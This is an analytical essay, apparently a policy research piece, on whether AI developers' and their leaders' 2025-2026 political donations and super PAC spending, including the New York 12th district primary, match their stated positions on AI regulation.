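When these records conflict, a signed letter about a specific bill should usually outweigh a PAC gift, because the gift may have been made for reasons unrelated to the bill.

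### Companies that speak and companies that give

Other industries offer some evidence of how closely corporate statements and spending are related. In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) collected 9,917 public stances by 836 companies that had belonged to the S&P 500 between 2008 and 2025. They used a language model to search about 52,000 news stories and press releases for cases where a company or its chief executive took a side on one of nine partisan issues, including climate change, abortion and guns. People checked 200 of the stances and found that 3.5 percent were not stances.

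The table shows how strongly each pair of the three activities is correlated, after adjusting for company size, industry and year. The middle column covers only companies that did both activities in a given year. The last column shows the correlation between doing one at all and doing the other at all.

| Activities | 10 percent more of the first goes with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and donations | 3.1 percent more donations | 0.25 |
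| Lobbying and stances | 0.7 percent more stances | 0.12 |
| Donations and stances | 0.15 percent more stances, indistinguishable from zero | 0.11 |

Companies that lobby heavily also tend to donate heavily, but neither is a good predictor of how often a company takes a public stance. Donations rise before elections, while public stances cluster in months when an issue is in the news.

The estimates compare how much companies speak with how much they spend. They leave out whether the candidates a company funded agreed with what it said, so they don't show that corporate talk is empty. A company that took a stance on abortion and gave all its money to candidates who shared it would look the same in these estimates as one that took that stance and gave the same amount to candidates who opposed it.

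There is also good reason to doubt that the findings apply to AI developers talking about AI. Only 3 percent of the stances cited the company's interests in support of a policy. Another 73 percent publicised the company's own practices, such as hiring programmes, and the rest gave no business reason. A retailer's opinion on voting rights has little effect on its profits, whereas AI regulation determines what a developer may sell and how much it must spend on safety. A developer's political strategists probably read its statements on regulation before publication. That could make the statements match its political giving more closely than in Conway's data, or give the developer a stronger reason to disguise what it wants.

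Climate policy is a closer comparison, at least for companies that sell oil or cars. InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023) assessed almost 300 of the world's largest companies and found 58 percent at risk of a gap between their climate targets and their efforts to influence policy. Euronews (2023) names ExxonMobil, Glencore and the carmaker Stellantis among those lobbying for policies that conflict with their pledges. InfluenceMap's study did not examine political donations, but it suggests mismatches are common when regulation would affect a company's main business.

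### The pledges after 6 January 2021

A promise about donations is unusually easy to check because it is itself a prediction about giving. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, and 147 Republicans in Congress voted against certifying Joe Biden's election. Many companies then promised to change their giving. CNN (2021) surveyed about 280 Fortune 500 companies that had supported the objectors. In the final count, 36 said they would stop giving to them and 87 paused all their PAC donations. Most wouldn't say how long the pause would last.

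Li and DiSalvo (2022), in *Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?*, tracked the donations through September 2021. Nearly all of the 36 companies with specific pledges had kept them. Companies that had paused all donations gradually resumed them, including to objectors. This didn't necessarily break a promise, since a pause can be temporary. Li and DiSalvo found no systematic use of workarounds, such as gifts to the objectors' leadership PACs (committees that politicians use to fund their colleagues) or more donations from employees.

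Adherence to the specific pledges later weakened. Li and DiSalvo (2022) report in *Stakeholder activism can have a big influence on corporate political donations* that many more of the 36 companies had given to at least one objector by early 2022, though most still supported far fewer objectors than before.

News organisations disagreed about the pledges. PBS's *6 months after Capitol assault, corporate pledges fall flat* called them largely empty because companies including Walmart, Pfizer and AT&T had given to committees that helped objectors win re-election. A year after the attack, CBS News' *Most, but not all, corporations kept their post-January 6 PAC pledges* reported that 79 major companies had kept their promise not to give to objectors directly.

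The disagreement is partly about which gifts count. Intel had said it would not contribute to members who voted against certification. In February it gave $15,000 to the National Republican Congressional Committee, which works to elect House Republicans, according to Popular Information's *These corporations broke the commitments they made after January 6*. Intel broke its word in less than two months if gifts to party committees count, but kept it if only direct gifts do. More research into Intel's filings wouldn't settle which gifts should count.

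AT&T said its PAC had decided to "suspend contributions" to members of Congress who objected to certifying the 2020 election, but it never said when the suspension would end. Popular Information's *The January 6 corporate accountability index* later counted $694,400 from AT&T to 103 of the objectors, which did not necessarily break the promise. By June 2022, the newsletter's team had found 33 companies still keeping pledges about the objectors and 26 keeping a complete pause, according to GBH's *After Jan. 6, hundreds of corporations vowed to not donate to Republicans* (2022).

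Staff pressure, rather than the pledges, may have caused the restraint, and it may have produced the pledges too. In later work, Li (2024) found that companies whose employees had favoured members of Congress who upheld the election result gave less to objectors for a long time afterwards, even after accounting for what each company had pledged. AI developers could be especially sensitive to staff pressure because their researchers are hard to replace. If so, a match between their stated positions and their donations might reflect what the staff want more than what the leaders believe.

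### Working back from the results

Researchers at the Center for Political Accountability start with a policy outcome, identify the officials responsible and trace the money that helped elect them back to corporate treasuries. Much of that money passes through 527 groups, political organisations named after a section of the tax code. These include each party's associations of governors and attorneys general.

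The Center for Political Accountability's *Seventy-Five Leading Public Companies Undercut Their Climate Change Commitments* applied this method to emissions. It found that 75 companies with policies to cut greenhouse gases had given more than $770,000 directly to 16 candidates for state attorney general over three election cycles. Fifty-eight companies gave another $16.5 million to the Republican Attorneys General Association. Attorneys general who benefited then went to court in nine cases to block emissions cuts. Microsoft and Amazon were among the donors.

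*When Political Spending and Core Values Conflict* (Freed and Sandstrom, 2018) gives a similar account of North Carolina. Companies that promoted LGBTQ rights at work had funded committees that helped change control of the state's legislature in 2010 and elect a governor in 2012. The state later passed a law restricting which public toilets transgender people could use, and the donors faced boycott threats.

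This method is good at showing what the money helped bring about but much weaker as evidence of what the donors wanted. A company giving in 2010 could hardly have foreseen the North Carolina law. The Center for Political Accountability's *Conflicted Consequences* (2021) itself notes that companies lose control of their donations once a 527 group pools them. A company that wanted weaker emissions rules and one that wanted lower business taxes might both have given to the attorneys general's group, so a gift to it doesn't show which policy the donor wanted.

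A company's gifts can reveal more about its policy preferences after it has been warned that a recipient's positions conflict with its own. The Center for Political Accountability's *Corporate Political Activity* (2026) recommends that companies review every year whether their recipients' positions conflict with company values, and that the full board consider the results. If a review finds a conflict and the company still gives to the same group, it can no longer claim it didn't know about the conflict.

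### What a match proves

Suppose a developer says it wants mandatory audits, funds candidates who want them and lobbies for a bill to require them. Its spending matches its stated position, but critics can still argue that it wants audits because they would hurt its competitors.

A developer could support safety rules because they would hurt its smaller rivals. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Some start-ups would close or sell themselves to larger rivals. A developer that already pays for audits would have no new costs, and might help write the standard that everyone else had to meet. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. A developer using it would make the same statements, fund the same candidates and support the same bill as one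 worried about safety, so a match between its statements and its giving would not show which motive it had.

Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell take the objection further in a model that Bombardini and Trebbi summarise. In the model, a firm's profits depend only on which policy the government adopts, not on the facts that ought to decide the policy. The firm therefore lobbies for the same thing whatever the facts are, and politicians learn nothing from its lobbying. Likewise, if a developer would profit from strict rules whether or not AI was dangerous, its lobbying for them would not tell politicians whether AI was dangerous. Advocacy groups can be more credible because they care about the facts, but a firm can subsidise a group's lobbying and make that uninformative as well.

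The best reply is that the check is meant to test whether a developer wants a policy, not why. A developer that wants audits to hurt its competitors still wants audits, and a senator counting supporters of the bill can rely on that developer as long as its interests stay the same. The model's warning applies instead to people who treat the developer's donations as evidence that AI is dangerous.

The commercial explanation also depends on how a law is written. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on large developers, so they place little burden on start-ups. Critics can answer that a large developer's most important rivals are other large developers, and that a company with a big safety team would comply more cheaply than those rivals.

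Greg Brockman, whose fortune depends heavily on OpenAI, helped fund Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules. His gift is evidence against the claim that such rules reliably enrich the biggest developers, though he may have misjudged his interests, or the rules may suit OpenAI less than Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition is weaker evidence, because the firm invests in many start-ups that new rules might hurt. Opposing regulation can be as profitable as supporting it, so self-interest is a reason to doubt the donors on both sides.

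A developer that mainly wants to burden its rivals will sometimes favour different policies from one that is worried about safety. The first should support rules that match what it already does and resist exemptions for small companies. It should also oppose liability for harm caused by its own models, or a government power to delay its next release. The second should accept at least some rules that would cost it more than its competitors. Money for candidates who favour those rules would be much better evidence of concern about safety than money for candidates who favour audits the developer already pays for. But support for a costly bill is weaker evidence if the developer expects the bill to fail, because it then doesn't expect to bear the cost.

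### Mismatches and silence

In 2018 the supermarket chain Publix faced a boycott for supporting a candidate for governor of Florida who had called himself a sellout to the National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights group. Publix said it supported him because he was pro-business, not because he was pro-gun. That is plausible, and an investigator could test it by checking whether Publix also funded pro-business candidates who favoured gun control. But even if it was true, the candidate's views on guns did not stop Publix from donating.

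When a developer says it wants audits but funds opponents of audits, the mismatch shows that something else, such as access, taxes or party loyalty, mattered more to whoever approved the gift. It doesn't prove that the developer was lying about wanting audits. The staff who choose the PAC's recipients may not have consulted the staff who write about safety. If the gift came before the statement, the developer may simply have changed its mind.

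A mismatch between a developer's stated position and its giving is harder to excuse when the money is a large gift to a group that works only on AI policy and opposes that position. It is also harder to excuse when the developer gives to the same recipient again after a journalist has pointed out the conflict. If a developer said it supported mandatory audits and then paid for advertisements against the sponsor of an audit bill, a preference for the opponent's tax policy would be a weak explanation.

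A lack of recorded donations is weak evidence of what a company wants, largely because so much political money is undisclosed. *Is Corporate Political Spending Becoming Bad for Business* (2026) cites a Public Citizen estimate that corporations had spent $517 million on federal elections in the 2026 cycle by June, a third of their total since 2010. That estimate excludes money that passed through 501(c)(4) groups. A company with no recorded donations may have given through one of those groups, may have a policy of staying out of elections, or may not need to give. Walmart, for example, donates little to the congressional delegation from Arkansas, its home state, because so many voters there depend on the company that their representatives will listen to it anyway.

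A developer with no relevant gifts should never be scored as consistent. A lack of gifts is more informative when the developer is politically active on other issues. If it calls audits its top priority but spends $10 million on races where data centres are the main issue and gives nothing to supporters of audits, the difference between its stated priority and its spending needs explaining.

A company's giving record is stronger evidence of its policy preferences if the company also publishes its gifts to nonprofits. In 2025, the Center for Political Accountability's index gave 112 S&P 500 companies at least 90 percent for disclosure and oversight of election spending, up from 28 in 2015. The index covers only the S&P 500, so it did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic that year.

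### Gaming a known check

If investors and journalists begin to rely on a check like this, developers will learn how to pass it. A developer's PAC could give $5,000 to each of 20 supporters of audits, and the $100,000 total would look excellent in the public record. The company could then give $10 million to a nonprofit that campaigns against the audit bill and doesn't name its donors. Weighting the gifts by dollars wouldn't help, because the $10 million wouldn't appear in the record.

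In their foreword to *Conflicted Consequences*, the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argue that the least transparent money is probably the best guide to what donors value, since visible giving also has to serve a company's public image. This is reasonable but hard to test because researchers can't see the money. Li and DiSalvo searched for workarounds only in routes that leave a public record, and they warn that pressure on visible donations could push companies to "go dark". The Hill's *Few companies stick with pledge to shut off funding for GOP objectors* reports that Pfizer, Walmart and Home Depot did not disclose their gifts to 501(c)(4) groups.

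Developers can also keep their statements vague, leave it to a trade association to oppose a bill, or let executives give in their own names, which Bombardini and Trebbi note makes the company's involvement easier to deny. Some companies have faked public support. In the 1990s the tobacco company Philip Morris used a public relations firm to create a pro-smoking group that looked like a popular movement. The energy company Entergy paid consultants who hired actors to speak in favour of a new power plant at council meetings in New Orleans. The city fined Entergy $5 million when this came out.

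An investigator can make evasion riskier by sending every developer the same written questions, asking whether the company, or anything it controls, has given money to a nonprofit or trade group that works on AI policy, how much it gave, and with what restrictions. A refusal to answer is only weak evidence, because companies with nothing to hide refuse too. But a false answer could do lasting damage if the gift became public, as FirstEnergy's secret payments to a fund controlled by the speaker of Ohio's House did. Repeating the check over several elections would also help, since some companies that kept their pledges in 2021 not to fund members of Congress who objected to certifying the 2020 election were funding them again by 2022.

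A match is weaker evidence of sincerity when developers game the check. Suppose 80 percent of developers that want audits would pass, along with 20 percent of those that don't. A pass is then four times as likely from a sincere developer as from an insincere one. If the insincere developers learn how the check works and their pass rate rises to 60 percent, the ratio falls to 1.33, about as informative as the split between parties in the earlier example. A mismatch loses less of its value as evidence, because hardly any developer would have a reason to fake one.

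## What the 2025-2026 record shows, developer by developer

The best test in the 2026 record is the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent against Alex Bores, while Public First's spent in support of him. Bores had already written an AI law, so his position on regulation was clear.

### The Manhattan primary

The district covers upper and midtown Manhattan, and the seat opened when Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire. Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir engineer, said he quit the company over its work on immigration enforcement. He co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. The act makes major AI companies report on their safeguards against "catastrophic" risks that could injure more than 50 people, according to *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026),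 an Associated Press report from the week before the vote.

Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted a modified version, which became law in December 2025. The group kept campaigning against Bores even though it had no bill left to stop in New York, so the campaign made more sense as a warning to other politicians.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, reads it that way. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future wanted politicians to know it would target anyone who pushed AI regulation without the industry's input. Public First, he said, wanted them to know they could count on its support. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores, similarly said he got involved because of threats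 to "make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation.

Public First had little policy at stake either. Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher, had supported the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told Brown and colleagues, "We win either way." If Public First believed this, it must have spent over $13 million on one of the two candidates for something besides a vote in Congress, such as proof that writing an AI law does not end a politician's career.

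Lasher won on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came a close second and Jack Schlossberg a distant third. In his victory speech Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He then pledged to pursue much the same regulation as Bores.

It is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was the favourite and that former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. The network did not publicly celebrate. One critic told Axios that the network knew it had not caused Bores's defeat, though it also had little to celebrate in a winner who wanted the same laws as Bores.

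### Why the published totals differ

News reports give at least five different totals for the race. Most of the differences come from the date and from which committees the reporter counted.

| Published total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $2.4 million against | Industry spending by early April | Shaw |
| $7.6 million against, over $10 million for | Both sides, a week before the vote | Brown and colleagues |
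| $8.1 million against, about $15 million for | The two main networks, whole race | Stan |
| $21.3 million | The two main networks, for and against combined | Sledge |
| $27 million | $8 million against, $19 million for, including other committees | Rogelberg |

Citation Needed puts Public First's support at $13.2 million. Adding the $8.16 million Think Big spent against Bores gives about $21.4 million, which matches Sledge's total. The $27 million also includes groups outside the two networks. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts support from three AI-focused committees at nearly $19 million. Dream NYC spent about $2.5 million of that. If Larsen paid the $3.5 million he pledged, the money from Public First, Dream NYC and Larsen adds up to $19.2 million.

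Stan's figure of about $15 million for Public First doesn't fit this sum. It may come from a fuller count, since Transformer's total for the network's Democratic arm is also higher than Citation Needed's. If so, spending in support of Bores was closer to $21 million. By any of these counts, AI donors as a group spent at least twice as much helping Bores as attacking him.

The totals give a more accurate picture than headlines about a war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company paid for any of this from its treasury. The Brockmans supplied about a third of the $75.8 million that Leading the Future had raised by the end of June, so their proportional share of the spending against Bores was about $2.7 million. On the other side, named Anthropic employees gave $3.15 million to Public First's super PACs and $790,000 to Dream NYC. Even if the groups had spent all of it on Bores, that would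 be about a fifth of the $19 million.

Carson rejected the description of the race as a corporate fight. He said Public First had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave its first $20 million. But Public First doesn't name most of those donors, so outsiders can't check how many have ties to Anthropic.

### What the advertisements were about

An early advertisement against Bores did warn of a patchwork of state AI laws. Later ones attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software the immigration agency ICE uses. That complaint was odd because the network's Republican arm had taken money apparently linked to Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

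In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate, as a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement never explicitly mentioned AI. Its closest reference was to Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

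Consultants choose advertising subjects that move voters, and AI is rarely one of them. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th, according to Rogelberg. Even a network that cared only about AI law would therefore have good reason to advertise about something else, so the Palantir advertisements don't show that Leading the Future objects to immigration enforcement.

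Such advertisements weaken any claim that the network was making a public case for national AI rules, and they make it hard to treat a win as voters' approval of those rules. The choice of target is still good evidence of the network's policy preferences. Leading the Future could have attacked any Democrat in the country over immigration, but it spent nearly all of its attack money on the one who had written an AI law.

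Some advertisements were about AI. In Kansas, a conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future supported Senator Roger Marshall, who lost. Its advertisement praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit", according to White. The advertisement is evidence of the group's stated aims as well as its targets.

A committee's choice of targets can also be misleading. In a March House primary in Illinois, Think Big spent over $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). But both committees also opposed progressive candidates in the state who wanted relatively heavy regulation of AI, so Public First does not simply back whoever promises the strictest rules.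 It may prefer moderates who can win Republican votes for a bill, or consider some of the progressives' proposals too strict.

The $1 million also conflicts with Citation Needed's count, in which Public First spent nothing against Democrats during the cycle. The committee may have reported advertisements attacking Jackson as support for one of his opponents. The Schedule E filing for each advertisement would show whether it did.

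### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. About a third of it went to the Bores race, leaving an average of roughly $780,000 for each of the other seats. The total is consistent with White's figure of $250 million for crypto and AI combined, of which crypto accounts for about $170 million.

Leading the Future spent more supporting Darline Graham's losing Senate campaign in South Carolina than on any other November race, but published figures differ. Stan reports $4.8 million. White, writing the morning after the vote, reports nearly $4.1 million and says that includes Graham's primary runoff. Late filings could explain the gap. If Stan's figure also includes the runoff, the network spent less than $4.8 million on the general election.

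Other AI money did little better in close races. Alliance for a Better Future backed losing Republicans in the Senate races in Michigan, Maine and Iowa. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican House primary in North Carolina, but she then lost to the incumbent, Don Davis. Public First spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who lost in November. It had more success in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel.

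Public First overstated the results when, according to Stan, it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most Republicans in the closest races lost regardless of which AI network had supported them, and Democrats were winning across the country for reasons that had little to do with AI. Voters' rejection of AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night is better evidence of their mood. The In These Times opinion article *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* also argues that most of the industry's spending failed.

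The losses show how little the money achieved, but the spending is still evidence of the donors' preferences. Leading the Future's decision to pay for advertisements backing Graham was evidence of what it wanted at the time, whether or not she won.

In October, before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The remark is weak evidence that he disagreed with what the money was for, because he was commenting on results, and someone who shared all of Leading the Future's aims could have said the same. He also had reason to play down a network that had caused his company so much trouble.

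The network was cautious in close races even though it had money to spend. Axios reported that it held $31 million in July, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) puts the total across its committees at $34 million in October.

### OpenAI

In a June 2026 statement, OpenAI supported "thoughtful regulation, rigorous testing of powerful AI systems, strong safety standards". Testing is the only item specific enough to check, and the statement leaves open whether the law should require it. The company had been more definite in March 2025, when it asked the White House for a federal approach that would relieve developers of the hundreds of AI bills then pending in state legislatures.

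OpenAI has given no money to candidates or super PACs, so there is no company-level giving to compare with either statement. Among its leaders, the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Altman made much smaller gifts that look like attempts to gain access. Other employees gave mostly to the pro-regulation side.

The Brockmans have not paid their second $25 million. Leading the Future said the couple would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026, and told the New York Times in February that the second gift would arrive by the end of March. It did not arrive in that quarter or the next, according to Stan. Americans for Financial Reform, which counted gifts up to late July, also puts the couple's total at $25 million. In a June message to staff, Brockman ruled out further gifts only "at this time".

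The Brockmans made the first gift in 2025, when OpenAI was asking for relief from state laws, as was Leading the Future. The gift was consistent with the company's position at the time, so the dates don't support the view, held by many of OpenAI's critics, that it proves the company's talk of safety is insincere. About ten days after OpenAI published its newer statement, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more.

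However, Think Big was still spending against Bores in June, after the position had changed, and the Brockmans could not take their gift back. Brockman had said in May that he disagreed with some of the network's spending decisions, but he did not make clear which. A public objection to the campaign against Bores would have been good evidence that he no longer supported it.

He said he stopped because of the distraction at work, so he may still share Leading the Future's goals. The Guardrails Alliance claimed that pressure from inside and outside the company had changed his mind about the money.

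### Anthropic

Anthropic's stated position is the most specific of the five. In July 2026 it wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient." It said governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and impose civil penalties, and should "have a way to slow or block" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also wanted mandatory testing and independent evaluation for the most powerful models, and tighter export controls on advanced chips.

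Anthropic gave $40 million from its treasury to Public First Action, on condition that none of it went to election work. A developer that opposed binding rules would be very unlikely to fund a campaign for them, so the gifts pass the most important part of the check. They are consistent with wanting stronger safeguards in general, but they don't show that Anthropic would welcome a government power to block its own next model. Public First Action campaigns for many kinds of safeguards, and most would restrict Anthropic less than that power would.

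When Anthropic made its first gift, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums flowed to the other side, according to Michigan Public. An investigator can partly check that motive against the timing, since Leading the Future had announced over $100 million six months earlier. Kovacevich believes Leading the Future was itself responding to Anthropic's support for state laws.

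Dario Amodei's $1 million gift to Public First's super PAC in May was the largest that any of Anthropic's leaders made to a group working on AI policy. It came before the Bores primary but after the Illinois primaries, so it can't have paid for the advertisements against Jackson. The gift is consistent with what Amodei says. It was also a very small part of his fortune, if he is about as wealthy as Tom Brown.

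AnthroPAC's gifts don't reveal a policy preference because they went to influential members with opposing views on AI. Brown's gifts to Republicans don't reveal one either. Staff gave about $3.9 million, most of it to Public First's super PACs. Their giving is consistent with the company's position, but it mainly shows what the staff believe.

Anthropic's contribution is small relative to its revenue, but unusual. The $40 million it gave in February and July equals about 0.12 percent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was roughly $33 billion. That estimate is based on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and growth rates that Fortune reported in November; the quarterly figure came from a securities filing. Large US companies averaged about 0.05 percent for all forms of political influence in 2015-2016, so Anthropic gave this one group more than twice that proportion.

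A company might spend 0.12 percent of its revenue for many reasons, including to improve its reputation, so the objection about self-interest applies fully here.

### Meta

Meta put its money into state politics, which federal records don't cover. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project, which can work in any state, and a California committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Early in 2026 it added Forge the Future Project, which first supported Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which first supported Democrats in Illinois. Both states held their primaries in March.

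Axios reports $45 million for one of Meta's committees and $65 million for a pair of them. Meta had committed $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to the California committee, which adds up to $65 million. The $65 million is therefore probably the budget for all four committees, and adding it to the $45 million would overstate Meta's spending by $45 million. Even $65 million is only about 0.03 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion.

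When Meta launched the committees, Brian Rice, a vice president for public policy at the company, said that inconsistent state regulation threatened American investment in AI and that California's rules could stifle innovation. The four committees try to elect friendlier state legislators, which a company that wanted strict state AI laws would be unlikely to do, so Meta's giving is consistent with its stated position.

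This is the easiest of the five cases to attribute. The company itself gave the money, and the committees depend on it so heavily that they clearly represent the company's views.

Meta's motives may have less to do with AI than its statements suggest. State legislatures also regulate social media, especially children's use of it, and Meta has much more revenue at risk there than in AI models. The American Technology Excellence Project lists parents' control over their children's apps among its causes. Recording each candidate's position on both subjects would help show which mattered more to Meta. If its committees supported legislators who voted for AI safety bills but against limits on social media, AI was probably the lesser concern.

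### Google

Google also asked the White House in March 2025 for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. There is little giving that might confirm or contradict that preference. The company's $1 million donation to President Trump's inaugural fund looks like a bid for goodwill. A few executives gave small sums to Senator Pete Ricketts, but nothing in his record suggests that AI was the reason. Public First, which wants nearly the opposite of what Google requested, spent $263,000 on Ricketts in his primary.

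Employees were more active. According to published counts, DeepMind staff gave at least $320,000. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that Google and DeepMind employees have donated to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit.

The largest political spending by anyone connected with Google was co-founder Sergey Brin's campaign against a proposed California tax on billionaires. He had spent $102 million by October fighting the tax, which could cost him $13 billion, according to Fortune. His spending exceeded what all the AI super PACs spent on Congress. Because it had nothing to do with AI, adding it to Google's "AI giving" would make the total meaningless.

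Google scores as silent, but it has 45 lobbyists on AI and related subjects, so it probably cares about AI legislation. With that much direct access, it can press for preemption without funding anyone's campaign.

### SpaceX

SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Elon Musk controls both. Musk has given at least $276 million to political causes, nearly seven times Anthropic's total. SpaceX is a large federal contractor, so it may not give to federal campaigns from its treasury, and an investigator has to look at Musk's personal giving instead.

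His statements on AI favour regulation more than his reputation suggests. In August 2024 he wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, the safety bill that OpenAI's leaders opposed. But Brown and colleagues count him among the technology leaders who have embraced Trump and the idea of removing most government regulation. These positions are compatible if he regards AI as an exception.

Musk's position on AI regulation can't be inferred from his donations. He has strong views on immigration, government spending and the courts, and his companies depend on launch contracts, car safety rules and satellite licences. Nearly any gift to a Republican could serve several of these interests. Splitting the $276 million evenly among his possible aims would be guesswork, and counting all of it as money for or against AI regulation would be worse.

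The networks that work only on AI offer a better test of whether AI law motivated Musk's giving. Leading the Future's largest listed donor after the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave $500,000, so if Musk gave it anything, it was tiny by his standards. Public First's nonprofit keeps most of its donors secret, though they include employees of X, Musk's social network, according to the article on Lieu's website. Musk can spend hundreds of millions on elections, so he could have transformed either network. He seems not to have tried, which suggests that AI law was not among his main reasons for giving, or that he expected to influence it by talking to the president.

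### The verdicts

The table scores each developer on the position it held when the money was given or, for Google and SpaceX, on the clearest position available.

| Developer | Position tested | Verdict | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws (2025); testing and strong safety standards (2026) | Company silent. The Brockmans' gift is consistent with the 2025 position, and nobody has made a comparable gift to test the 2026 one | Brockman gave out of personal conviction, and stopped because of trouble at work |
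| Anthropic | Binding safeguards on the most powerful models | Treasury and Amodei consistent. PAC silent | The rules would hurt competitors more than Anthropic |
| Meta | Opposition to a patchwork of state AI rules | Consistent | Meta mainly wants to limit regulation of social media |
| Google | Federal law overriding state rules on advanced models | Silent | Lobbying makes donations unnecessary |
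| SpaceX | Support for some AI safety regulation | Silent | Musk's other political and business aims explain the money |

No developer scores as inconsistent, partly because the check is lenient towards companies that give through individuals or not at all. The Brockmans' gift would have counted against OpenAI if the company had published its 2026 statement a year earlier, or if the couple had paid the second $25 million after the statement came out.

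### Giving before and after the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The call is hard to compare with their donations because most of the AI money had gone out months before. The networks did most of their spending in the primaries, which were nearly over by September.

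Anthropic held this position before the call. In July, in the statement accompanying its second $20 million, it asked for a way to slow or block dangerous models. That month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies also signed an open letter to ask the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Some staff donations to Public First and the Guardrails Alliance came even earlier, so those donors had given money to support regulation before their leaders publicly asked for a slowdown.

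The change was greater for OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund a network that attacked an author of AI safety legislation, and now the company's chief executive wanted the industry to slow down. Brockman's decision in June to stop giving is weak evidence of an earlier change of mind, given the reason for it.

Altman's interviews in October suggest how limited that position may be. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that Altman said the world should accept some harm from AI in return for its benefits, and that a gap with Anthropic over regulation remained. He did not include catastrophic risks in the harm people should accept, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. At about the same time, the industry was signing a voluntary safety agreement with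 the Trump administration. Voluntary agreements need no votes in Congress, so a company that prefers them has no reason to fund candidates who would make them law.

Amodei's proposals are easier to test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November after the election, he asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules for their own benefit.

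The waiting period would hurt Anthropic, since the company has one of the strongest models and uses its models in its own research. It would hurt less if every competitor had to wait too. Money from Anthropic's leaders for members of Congress who support the wait would be better evidence than another gift for safeguards in general, especially if those members also wanted rules that Anthropic had opposed. For Altman, Hassabis and Musk, any sizeable gift to such members would depart from their record so far.
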